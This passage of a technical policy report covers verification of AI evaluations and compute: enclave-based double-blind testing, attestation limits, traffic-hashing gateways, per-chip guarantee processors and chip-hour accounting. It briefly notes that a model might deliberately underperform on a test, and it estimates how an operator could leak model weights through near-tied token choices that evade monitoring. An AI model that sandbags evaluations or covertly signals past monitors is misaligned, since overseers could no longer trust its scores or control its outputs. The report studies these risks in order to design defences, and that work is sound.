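3. Staff at both organisations reviewed and signed all the code, without seeing each other's real files.
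4. Microsoft's and Nvidia's attestation services checked the enclave's signed record of its firmware, virtual machine and application.
5. The two servers sent the real files to the enclave over an encrypted connection. The enclave ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the code took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

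The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test. Participants also had to deal with a lot of technical detail, and some asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who worked with OpenMined, similarly reports that organisations struggled to interpret the security guarantees and agree on how the rules applied, even when the enclave's protections worked.

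### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step protocol that covers both the test and the answers users receive afterwards.

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the enclave that will run the test, another enclave makes a smaller version by storing each weight in fewer bits. It signs the hashes of both versions, so others can confirm that one came from the other.
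2. **Audit.** The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes a single combined result, with an attestation that links it to the hashes of the model and the test.
3. **Use.** The developer loads the model into an enclave that serves users. This enclave shuts down if the model's hash differs from the audited one. Otherwise, it attaches an attestation to each answer that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

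Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals for the protocol:

- The attestation identifies the model's weights and code.
- The result comes from an approved version of the audit.
- The weights and the test data stay secret.
- Anyone can inspect the enclave's software and the published hashes.
- Nothing from one user's session remains for the next.
- Users can check that an answer came from the audited model.

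The auditor and a regulator agree on a test that the developer never sees. To protect its weights, the developer relies on a sandbox that restricts what the test code can do, and on the rule that only one combined result leaves the enclave. In OpenMined's pilot, by contrast, the model's owner read and signed the evaluation code.

The researchers tested the design themselves, using public benchmarks and Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-8B, so the test involved no real secrets. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through a 4-bit version of the model in an AWS Nitro Enclave. For comparison, they ran a 16-bit version on an ordinary AI chip.

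| | Enclave, 4-bit model | AI chip, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

Nitro Enclaves could not use AI chips, so the model ran on four ordinary processor cores. This cost about 48 times as much per token as running it on an AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of the ordinary processor without an enclave, which the enclave more than doubles. At 1.84 tokens per second, generating the half million tokens of answers in the earlier weapons evaluation would take about three days. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with AI chips to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Asad and Grunseid's later measurements on such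 chips suggest it could be far lower.

The attestation from the preparation step shows that the smaller model came from the larger one, but the two can score differently, so auditing the smaller model only approximates auditing the larger one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. That would make it harder to pass off a false result, but one broken enclave would be enough to leak the model or the questions.

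### The Gemini trials

Google DeepMind announced its trials in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026). The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit that works on standards for auditing AI. The technical report on the trials is *Double Blind Evals*, by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026). Google employs half of the report's 30 authors, including Trask, who also belongs to OpenMined.

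Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the software that runs it. AVERI used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, which try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The tests ran on Google Cloud, and AVERI's used a single H100 and an Intel processor with TDX.

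According to Isaac and colleagues, Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* gives the same account and adds that Google could not see the responses either. The technical report shows that the confidentiality also depended on trusting Google, although both accounts describe it as a technical guarantee.

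In a test like this, each side may have secret code as well as secret files. PySyft lets the developer and the evaluator hide parts of their code before the other side reviews it. A tool then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. For example, a hidden part of the model could multiply two matrices but not open a network connection. The enclave runs nothing until both sides approve.

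Gemini's software did not fit this scheme because it uses Google's own functions, and the team judged that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved functions. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

Code inside an enclave can read whatever the enclave decrypts, including the prompts. Trask and colleagues warn that unexamined code might copy a user's data to the outside. Google's model server communicated through connections inside the machine, which probably made a leak harder.

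The attestation had two other weaknesses. Google publishes the source code and reference hashes for the enclave's operating system, but outsiders cannot check the hashes by building an identical copy, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues plan to return to these problems in later work.

### Four claims about an evaluation

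A statement that a model passed a safety test can include four separate claims, and an attestation supports some much better than others.

| Claim | What the attestation can establish | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The test was run | Approved code processed a particular model and set of questions | Whether there were other, unreported runs |
| The score is genuine | The code produced this score, if it did the grading inside the enclave | Any grading done elsewhere |
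| The tested model is the deployed one | Nothing, from the test alone | A matching hash from the machines that serve users |
| The test was a good one | Nothing | Expert judgement of the questions and the grading |

For the Gemini trials, the attestation may not even prove that the test was run on the intended model. It covered the software, but Google streamed the weights into the enclave at startup, and Trask and colleagues mention no hash of them. Without one, AVERI could not have used the attestation to tell Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from a more cautious copy. AVERI could have compared the answers with those of the public service, but a copy altered only to refuse dangerous requests might pass a comparison on harmless ones.

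A developer could also run a test many times and report only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite research on a company that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, then published the top scorer. Enclaves make this harder to hide from the evaluator, who has to supply the questions for each run and can count the runs.

In the Attestable Audits design, the test code computes the score inside the enclave, so the attestation covers the score. AVERI's staff instead decrypted Gemini's responses and graded them. Neither an attestation nor a zero-knowledge proof would cover human grading, so anyone relying on the scores would have to trust AVERI's grading. The technical report does not publish any scores.

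Secret questions make a test harder to judge, because outside experts cannot criticise them. MLCommons cautions that a good result on AILuminate does not mean a model is safe. The benchmark's prompts come from experts rather than real users, and results can vary considerably with the choice of prompts and errors in automatic grading. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, in which case the enclave would attest a genuine but misleading score.

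The technical report refers to both versions 1.0 and 1.4 of AILuminate's hazard standards. A published commitment to the test files would establish which prompts AVERI used without revealing them.

### Linking the tested model to the one on sale

A model's name does not identify its weights. The research group Epoch AI has separate entries for *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)*, a preview, and *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Sep 2025)*, a later release. A developer can also keep a name and change which model it refers to. According to TrustList's *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash API calls reroute to newer models*, requests for two other Gemini 2.5 models have gone to newer ones since 1 December 2026.

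Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer has a reason to switch models between a test and a release, because a cautious version may do better on a safety test but a more compliant one may sell better. They suggest giving every version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. A hash of the weights can serve as the identifier.

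The evaluation's attestation links a hash of the tested weights to the test result. The developer then serves customers from enclaves that hash the weights they receive and start only if the hash matches. A customer's software checks the serving enclave's attestation before it sends a prompt. Neither the customer nor the cloud provider has to see the weights.

Attestation protects only customers who check it. A developer could send their requests to the audited model and everyone else's to a different one. An auditor posing as a customer would miss this if its software asked for an attestation, because the developer would then send the auditor's requests to the audited model too. To prevent this, a regulator could require every copy of the developer's app to check attestations by default. An independent cloud provider could also confirm that the developer serves the model only from attested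 machines.

Changing a single weight in a model produces a completely different hash. If a developer retrains part of a model to fix a small error, the evaluator cannot tell from the new hash how much the model's behaviour has changed. Each new version would therefore need its own test, so a developer that updates its model every month would need 12 a year. Most of these tests could run automatically if both sides had already approved the code. The evaluator would still need new questions from time to time, because a model might eventually learn from ones that leaked.

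The weights are only part of what a customer uses. Hurel and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which adds such things as a user interface, sources of data and safety filters. Several of these can change a test result while the hash of the weights stays the same:

- **System prompts** are instructions that the developer places before the user's message. In the toxicity test, Schnabl and colleagues told Llama that it was a helpful assistant. A different instruction might have made it refuse more often.
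- **Sampling settings** control how much randomness goes into each answer and how long it can be. The same test used a temperature of 0.3 and a limit of 256 new tokens.
- **Tools** such as web search or a program for designing proteins can let a model do things it could not do alone.
- **Safety filters** are often separate models that block dangerous requests or answers.

If a model gives useful answers to 200 of 1,000 questions about building weapons, and a filter blocks 190 of those answers, a test of the model alone would give a score of 20 percent and a test of the whole system would give 1 percent. Both scores could be genuine. The lower one describes what ordinary customers can get, while the higher one matters if someone steals the weights or gets around the filter. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators need access to versions with and without safeguards, partly to measure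 how well the safeguards work.

The developer could publish a list of separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt, the settings, the tools and the filters. The serving enclave would attest the whole list, and an auditor could see which parts had changed since the test. But web search results change constantly, and a developer may need to update a filter within hours of discovering a new attack. A regulator would have to decide which changes require another test and which the developer only has to record.

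### When the developer also owns the cloud

Trask and colleagues describe an enclave's protection as strong if the user believes the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude against them. How strong it is in practice depends on who the provider and chip maker are.

| | 2024 pilot | Attestable Audits prototype | Gemini trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the model | Anthropic, using GPT-2 as a stand-in | The researchers, using Llama | Google |
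| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
| Maker of the secure hardware | AMD and Nvidia | Amazon | Intel and Nvidia |
| Who checks the attestation | Microsoft's and Nvidia's services, though anyone could run such a service | Anyone with Amazon's public key | Google's services |

The pilot had the most independent arrangement, since Microsoft was neither the developer nor the evaluator, but the model and questions used were public. The Gemini trials protected real secrets, but on machines run by the company whose model was being tested. None of the three combined a proprietary model with an independent cloud.

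AVERI wanted to keep its prompts from Google, but Google controlled the building, supplied code that AVERI could not fully inspect, and verified the attestation. Intel and Nvidia, not Google, made the chips, but a company with physical access to them might be able to extract keys or forge an attestation report. Google had little obvious reason to do this for one set of prompts, especially in a trial meant to build trust. A regulator could not rely on a company having so little reason to cheat if a failed test might keep a profitable model off the market.

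The trials are therefore evidence that the software works on a real model, but weaker evidence that a cloud provider can vouch for a customer's evaluation. An independent provider could confirm that the machine was in its data centre, as it could for a training run. The evaluator would check the chip makers' signatures itself, and the developer would provide a hash of the weights. Anthropic could arrange a test like this with Amazon or Google, its existing providers, although both have invested in Anthropic.

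Larger models would need more hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Trask and colleagues list encrypted clusters of machines as their next step. In the 2024 pilot, OpenMined and its partners warned that the timing of messages between chips in such clusters might reveal information about a model.

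### Does outside oversight need mutual privacy?

Bucknall and colleagues argue that effective outside evaluation of proprietary models requires privacy for both sides. They define a mutual privacy problem as one where two overlaps exist at once:

developer's secrets ∩ what the evaluator needs ≠ ∅

evaluator's secrets ∩ what the developer needs ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need internal details of a model that the developer wants to hide, and the developer may want to read the evaluator's confidential test code.

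Developers want to protect weights that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce, as well as the methods they used. Evaluators want to keep their questions out of training data, where they would inflate later scores. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark whose organisers tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their most closely guarded set away from OpenAI's servers.

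Secrecy matters even more when the test questions are themselves dangerous. A government test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain classified information, and the people who wrote it would not be comfortable sending it to a company's servers under any contract. In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed to research confidential evaluations with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the reasons for keeping models, data or benchmarks confidential.

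But "necessary" is too strong for outside testing in general. The UK's institute had already tested many models before the Gemini trials, and Isaac and colleagues acknowledge that contracts and promises not to record prompts have long kept outside tests confidential. An evaluator can also write new questions for each model, if writing them takes little work. The argument is more convincing for classified questions and for benchmarks that took years to build.

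Critics could object that confidential testing may keep evaluators from looking deeper into a model. In the Gemini trials, the evaluators sent prompts and read responses, which is known as black-box access. Bucknall and colleagues list several things that evaluators can learn only with more access:

- The probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token give more precise scores from fewer runs.
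- Its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, allow more powerful tests than its answers do.
- Details of its training can help explain why it behaves as it does.

*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes a scale of audits, from limited to very high assurance, with assurance rising as auditors get more access. AVERI's test of Gemini would presumably rank low on this scale. A developer could offer tests like this to look open while refusing more thorough audits.

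Evaluations in an enclave could use more than prompts and answers. If the developer approved, the evaluator's code could read the model's activations inside the enclave and release only a summary. An enclave could also compare secret test questions with the developer's attested training data and report how much they overlap. *Attestable Audits* and the Gemini trials did not try either approach.

Exploratory work would still be awkward, because a researcher who finds something odd in a model's activations wants to follow it up immediately, and each question depends on the last answer. If each new piece of code took 27 minutes to write and approve, as in the 2024 pilot, 100 follow-up questions would take 45 hours. Each request would also show the developer what the evaluator was investigating, so deeper access could reduce the evaluator's privacy.

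Evaluators who need this freedom will probably still have to work inside the developer's organization, as some already do. Trask and colleagues note that certain high-stakes evaluations need direct access to the weights, which some evaluators receive. But they know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret. For an evaluator whose only alternative is the developer's ordinary online service, an enclave protects the benchmark questions without reducing the evaluator's access.

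## Recording cluster traffic and re-running declared work

A developer may want to prove that it did not train on a particular dataset. A proof or attestation that covers every training step can support this claim for one model, but it is not enough for the whole company, because the developer may have trained another model without declaring it. The developer would also have to show completeness, meaning that the declared workloads are all the workloads that ran.

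Cloud providers could record everything that enters and leaves a cluster, or put a small processor beside each chip to log its work. In both cases, a verifier compares the declared work with the cluster's total capacity. The comparison can rule out a large hidden training run, but small fine-tuning runs fit within the margin of error, and the developer may also have chips elsewhere.

### Declared and undeclared work

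Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Two concern declared work:

- confirming that the developer did what it declared
- confirming that the declared work follows the rules

The other two concern undeclared work:

- confirming that the known clusters ran nothing else
- confirming that the developer has no hidden clusters

Retraining checks, zero-knowledge proofs and attestations mostly help with the first two tasks. A developer that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task the verifier did worst, so even excellent proofs of declared runs offer little protection if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

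A developer could also combine small violations, for instance by doing part of a forbidden run on spare capacity in a known cluster and the rest on hidden chips. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this. If a rule applies to runs above a certain size, the verifier would look for violations half that size in each place.

### A gateway that records all traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a "Secure Gateway Device" for the links between a data centre and the outside world. They designed it for agreements between governments that distrust each other. The prover is the data centre's operator, and the verifier is the other side's inspectorate. An outgoing packet of data passes through the gateway as follows:

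1. The gateway overwrites the parts of the packet's header that could carry a hidden message, such as port numbers, with random numbers. The operator and the verifier each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
2. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
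3. It hashes the packet's contents together with those of a set number of other packets, and sends only the hash to the verifier.
4. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the verifier. The operator can then check that only hashes leave.
5. Both sides record when the hash arrives, and the operator stores the contents.

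Incoming packets go through much the same process in reverse. The two sides never need a processor that both trust. This is useful because, according to research that Cankaya and colleagues cite, no single technique can assure a government that a capable adversary has not tampered with a chip's design or manufacture.

The verifier later picks a hash and asks the operator to account for it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and a model answered two prompts with 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator sends both prompts and answers to a secure facility, which rebuilds the packets, compares their hash with the recorded one and reruns the model. The verifier does not see the text. If 0.1 percent of the operator's records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at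 least one.

The gateway records traffic that crosses the cluster's boundary, but a hidden training run need not send anything out until it has finished. Cankaya and colleagues therefore aim to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving the cluster, though they acknowledge that the gateway does not directly prevent the work. To rule out a hidden run, the verifier must also show that the declared work did not leave enough capacity for one.

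The design is for clusters that serve users, but a similar record would help with training. If a customer stored a harmless dataset with its provider and streamed the real one from elsewhere, a gateway would hash the stream, and the customer would have to produce files that match the hashes. The gateway would not help if a program inside the cluster generated the data.

### Storage, cost and what has been tested

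Cankaya and colleagues estimated the data volumes for 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. Chatbot services often send each token separately, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting:

100,000 chips × 2,000 tokens per second × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes per second

Over a year, the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). At €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, the drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. That excludes spare copies and the servers needed to run the drives. The verifier would store another 200 petabytes if every packet had its own hash, but hashing 100 packets at a time would reduce this to 2 petabytes. Sending several tokens per packet would also reduce the amount the operator has to store.

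They estimate that about an eighth of a $4,000 programmable chip could hash 410 gigabits per second, more than the 320 the cluster would send. But they have only simulated the device, in Python, at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times slower than the cluster would need. They point out that other groups have built the main components separately, and that stock exchanges already use similar network taps to timestamp trades. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

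The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway. Inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and radio transmitters. Data could also be sent out as signals through the power lines.

### Why repeated runs differ

As with retraining, a rerun rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds them. For example, if a chip keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The order can change with the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which depends on how many other users send requests at the same moment.

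When two possible next tokens are almost tied, these differences can make a language model choose the other one, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. The new answer's hash then can't be used to check the original. The secure facility can still hash the stored answer to confirm that it is the one that left the cluster, then check whether the model could plausibly have chosen each token.

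A dishonest operator can use this tolerance to send a hidden message, by choosing between two tokens whenever they are close enough for the verifier to accept either. Cankaya and colleagues use research on this kind of check to estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips serving users at full speed, that comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A cluster of 1,000 chips could leak the weights of a 7-billion-weight model, at two bytes each, in about six and a half days. Faking hardware failures to send messages would leak only about a thousand bits a day from the larger cluster.

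The most direct remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues cite work from 2025, including some by the company Thinking Machines Lab, showing that many systems already give identical results if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software for one of its leading models that removes the dependence on batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed. An operator could also log the software versions, the random seeds and which requests shared a batch, so that the facility can recreate those conditions.

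The facility would then need the same type of chip as the operator, which a government might not trust if its rival made the chip. It could emulate the chip in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing. This usually wouldn't be a problem between a cloud provider and its customer, because the provider owns more of the same chips. If training became equally repeatable, a verifier could retrain a segment and demand an exact match, so a cheater could no longer hide changes within the tolerance.

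### Receipts from a processor beside each chip

A gateway monitors a cluster from the outside, whereas *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes monitoring the chips inside it. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that can read the data and instructions going in and out. This processor would sign a receipt for each piece of work that records the input data, the output and the number of operations. Other guarantee processors could combine these receipts into a simple statement, such as that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations, without revealing the details.

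The processor also has to confirm that the chip did the declared work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the processor recompute randomly chosen parts of the results. They would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a recent Nvidia chip for this task.

Adding up the receipts is harder than it sounds, because chips in a training run constantly pass results back and forth. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more, the result has taken 3,000 operations. If chip B then returns it and chip A adds its own 2,000 again, the total is wrongly 5,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this with a list that has a separate entry for each chip:

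1. Every chip starts with an empty memory and a count of zero.
2. When a chip sends data, its guarantee processor attaches the list of all the chips that contributed and their counts.
3. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.

Chip A's list would then show 2,000 operations for itself and 1,000 for chip B. For a cluster of a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

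A developer could still try to disguise the results of an earlier run as new training data to restart the count of operations from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect outside data and sign its hash, or that the system accept only data with a hash recorded months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten runs and at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

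Receipts can help a developer show that it did not use certain data. They can contain hashes of the data used in each workload, so the developer could show that all of it came from datasets an auditor had already approved. This is much stricter than checking that a forbidden file's hash is absent, because a developer could evade that check by changing one character of the file. But an auditor would have to approve every dataset the developer uses, however small.

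Guarantee processors would reveal much more than a gateway, including whether a chip was idle. But they need new hardware throughout the cluster, while a gateway needs it only at the boundary. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI development, counting from when a chip maker starts work. Replacing the network card in each server would be quicker. Petrie and Aarne describe one early prototype, which relies on detailed power measurements.

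### How much work could fit in the gap

A cluster of 1,000 H100s that runs for 30 days offers:

1,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 720,000 chip-hours

Suppose verified workloads, including confirmed idle time, account for 690,000 of a cluster's 720,000 chip-hours in a month. The remaining 30,000 would be too few for a run at the biological threshold of 10^23 operations, which takes about 82,000 chip-hours at 34 percent utilisation. The provider could therefore support the claim that the cluster did not complete such a run that month, without seeing any of the customer's files.

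This conclusion depends on several assumptions.

- **Speed of the hidden run.** At the H100's usual peak of 10^15 operations per second, a hidden run would need 93 percent utilisation to reach the threshold in 30,000 chip-hours, which is unrealistic. But the chip can perform nearly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. In that format, 47 percent would be enough, not far above the 40 percent that Heim and Egan assumed for a large run.
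- **Efficiency of the declared work.** The customer could claim that its declared jobs took longer than they really did. If it overstated their 690,000 chip-hours by about 7.5 percent, the hidden capacity would grow to 82,000.
- **Length of the period.** A customer could pause a run and resume it the next month. Three months with the same gap would leave 90,000 chip-hours.

The verifier therefore has to keep a running total over many months. Baker and colleagues propose catching overstated jobs by comparing power measurements with the declared work. They also warn that companies could falsely claim to be doing work other than AI. For example, a large AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion on weather simulations should arouse suspicion.

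Small runs escape even a careful calculation. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight model from the earlier example on a billion tokens takes:

6 × (7 × 10^9 weights) × 10^9 tokens = 4.2 × 10^19 operations

At 34 percent utilisation, one such run would take about 34 chip-hours, so the unexplained 30,000 chip-hours could hold more than 850 of them. The provider therefore could not show that nobody had trained on a forbidden dataset of, say, a billion tokens of pathogen sequences. To exclude even one run, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.99 percent of the cluster's time.

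### Work done elsewhere

The calculation also covers only one cluster. A customer could use 30,000 unexplained chip-hours at each of three providers, and each provider would correctly report that its unexplained hours were too few for a run at the threshold. The customer could easily move the half-finished model between providers, because an 84-gigabyte checkpoint takes about 11 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

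A regulator could collect the unexplained hours from every provider and add them up by customer, if identity checks could identify one customer behind several companies. Gateway records might also show the same hash in one provider's outgoing traffic and another's incoming traffic, in which case the regulator could ask what the file was. The customer could prevent a match by encrypting the file differently for each transfer, but it would still have to explain both transfers if a verifier picked them for checking.

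These methods don't work for chips that no provider or regulator knows about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) concluded that as dangerous models came to need less computing, monitoring known chips and tracking new ones under an international agreement would remain feasible, but finding hidden ones would become intractable. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 128 chips needed to reach the biological threshold in under four weeks would use about 1 percent of that power.

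Koopmanschap and Barten also cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the others belong to smaller known companies or to owners in China, but hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner. Even 100,000 chips would make about 780 clusters of 128.

### What a commercial provider could adopt now

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers for verifying agreements between states. In principle, each could detect both false declarations and undeclared work. A commercial provider already has parts of some of these layers.

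| Layer | What it would do | What a provider could use now |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Sign records of the work each chip does | Confidential computing, for customers who use it |
| Network taps | Compare traffic with the declared work | Switches and network cards that can record traffic |
| External sensors | Compare power use with the declared work | Power meters and billing records |
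| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | A reporting channel for its own staff |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Questions to customers, if the contract allows them |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence without the developer's cooperation | Nothing |

The easiest step for a provider is to ask large customers to assign every chip-hour on their bills to a declared job or to idle time. The provider also controls the network between machines, so it can confirm how many chips a customer linked together and how much data could leave the cluster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests exempting small clusters with slow outside connections from closer checks.

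A provider could also hash traffic at the edge of a customer's cluster. If the customer encrypts the traffic, the provider can hash the encrypted data while the customer keeps the keys and the contents. A secure facility could later decrypt the parts a regulator chose to check, as Cankaya and colleagues propose for data centres that encrypt their internal links. For training, storing the 8 terabytes of tokens from the earlier example would cost only about €140 at the hard drive price they use.

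Such a provider could leave out the most elaborate parts of the gateway, the random numbers and fixed release times. These are meant to stop an operator from smuggling out small secrets, whereas a training customer has to bring in terabytes of data and take out gigabytes of weights. The provider and the customer are also separate companies, so the customer does not control the recording equipment.

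Traffic between the chips would reveal more about what they are doing, but it is much harder to use. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap on a server's network connection would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, and a tap on an individual chip would fill one even faster. The taps would therefore have to record random samples or analyse the data immediately. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

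Other parts of these designs make sense mainly between rival states. They include enclosures that destroy a chip if someone opens them, inspections of chip factories and joint examination of every component. Petrie and Aarne note that cloud providers could act as trusted intermediaries under domestic regulation, while rival states may have nobody they all trust with such access.

A developer that owns its data centre is closer to the second case. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80 percent of its computing to serve users and 20 percent for training, while the whole facility works on one large training run. An independent provider might notice this from how the machines were connected. Baker and colleagues also suggest making providers responsible for reporting violations, so that a failure to report could count as a sign of complicity.

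Whistleblowers and interviews could help with large projects because many people work on them. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited more than 1,200 for its first Gemini models. But a fine-tuning run of 34 chip-hours could be the work of one engineer.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Equipment that can verify that a developer did nothing forbidden can also reveal much of the developer's work to a government or provider. The gateway sends the verifier only hashes, but the operator has to store the recorded traffic itself for as long as the agreement requires. For a chatbot, that would include every user's questions and the answers they received. A court could demand the archive, or a thief could steal it.

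Even the hashes can reveal text if each one covers too little of it. A language model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash every possible one-token packet in advance and match the recorded hashes against that list. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

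Guarantee processors raise a more serious concern because they can enforce rules as well as check them. A government could require chips to obtain a licence that expires every few months, then shut down a company's chips by refusing to renew it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that a global system of this kind "would have significant potential for abuse" and proposes several safeguards:

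- The processors could issue receipts without any power to block work.
- Several states could have to approve each change to the rules, so that no government could impose one alone.
- Chips could always remain free to run certain harmless workloads, even without a licence.
- Anyone could inspect the processors' design and software.

These safeguards depend on the people who control the updates. The original plan was to make it impossible for later updates to add surveillance, but the proposal concludes that this is probably not feasible in early versions. It also argues that a system without enforcement would give states no new coercive power, because a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. That understates the risk, since governments would probably monitor more companies if the equipment were already installed and cheap to use.

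Baker and colleagues propose limiting verification to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, which would leave universities, small companies and ordinary users alone. They advise caution with any equipment that can enforce rules, and decline to recommend better lie detectors for interviews because governments could abuse them. But limiting verification to large projects would conflict with a rule like the US one on biological models. Two thousand chips running for 60 days provide 2.9 million chip-hours, about 35 times what a run at the biological threshold needs. To find runs at that threshold, a government would have to monitor many of the smaller customers that the limit is meant to protect.
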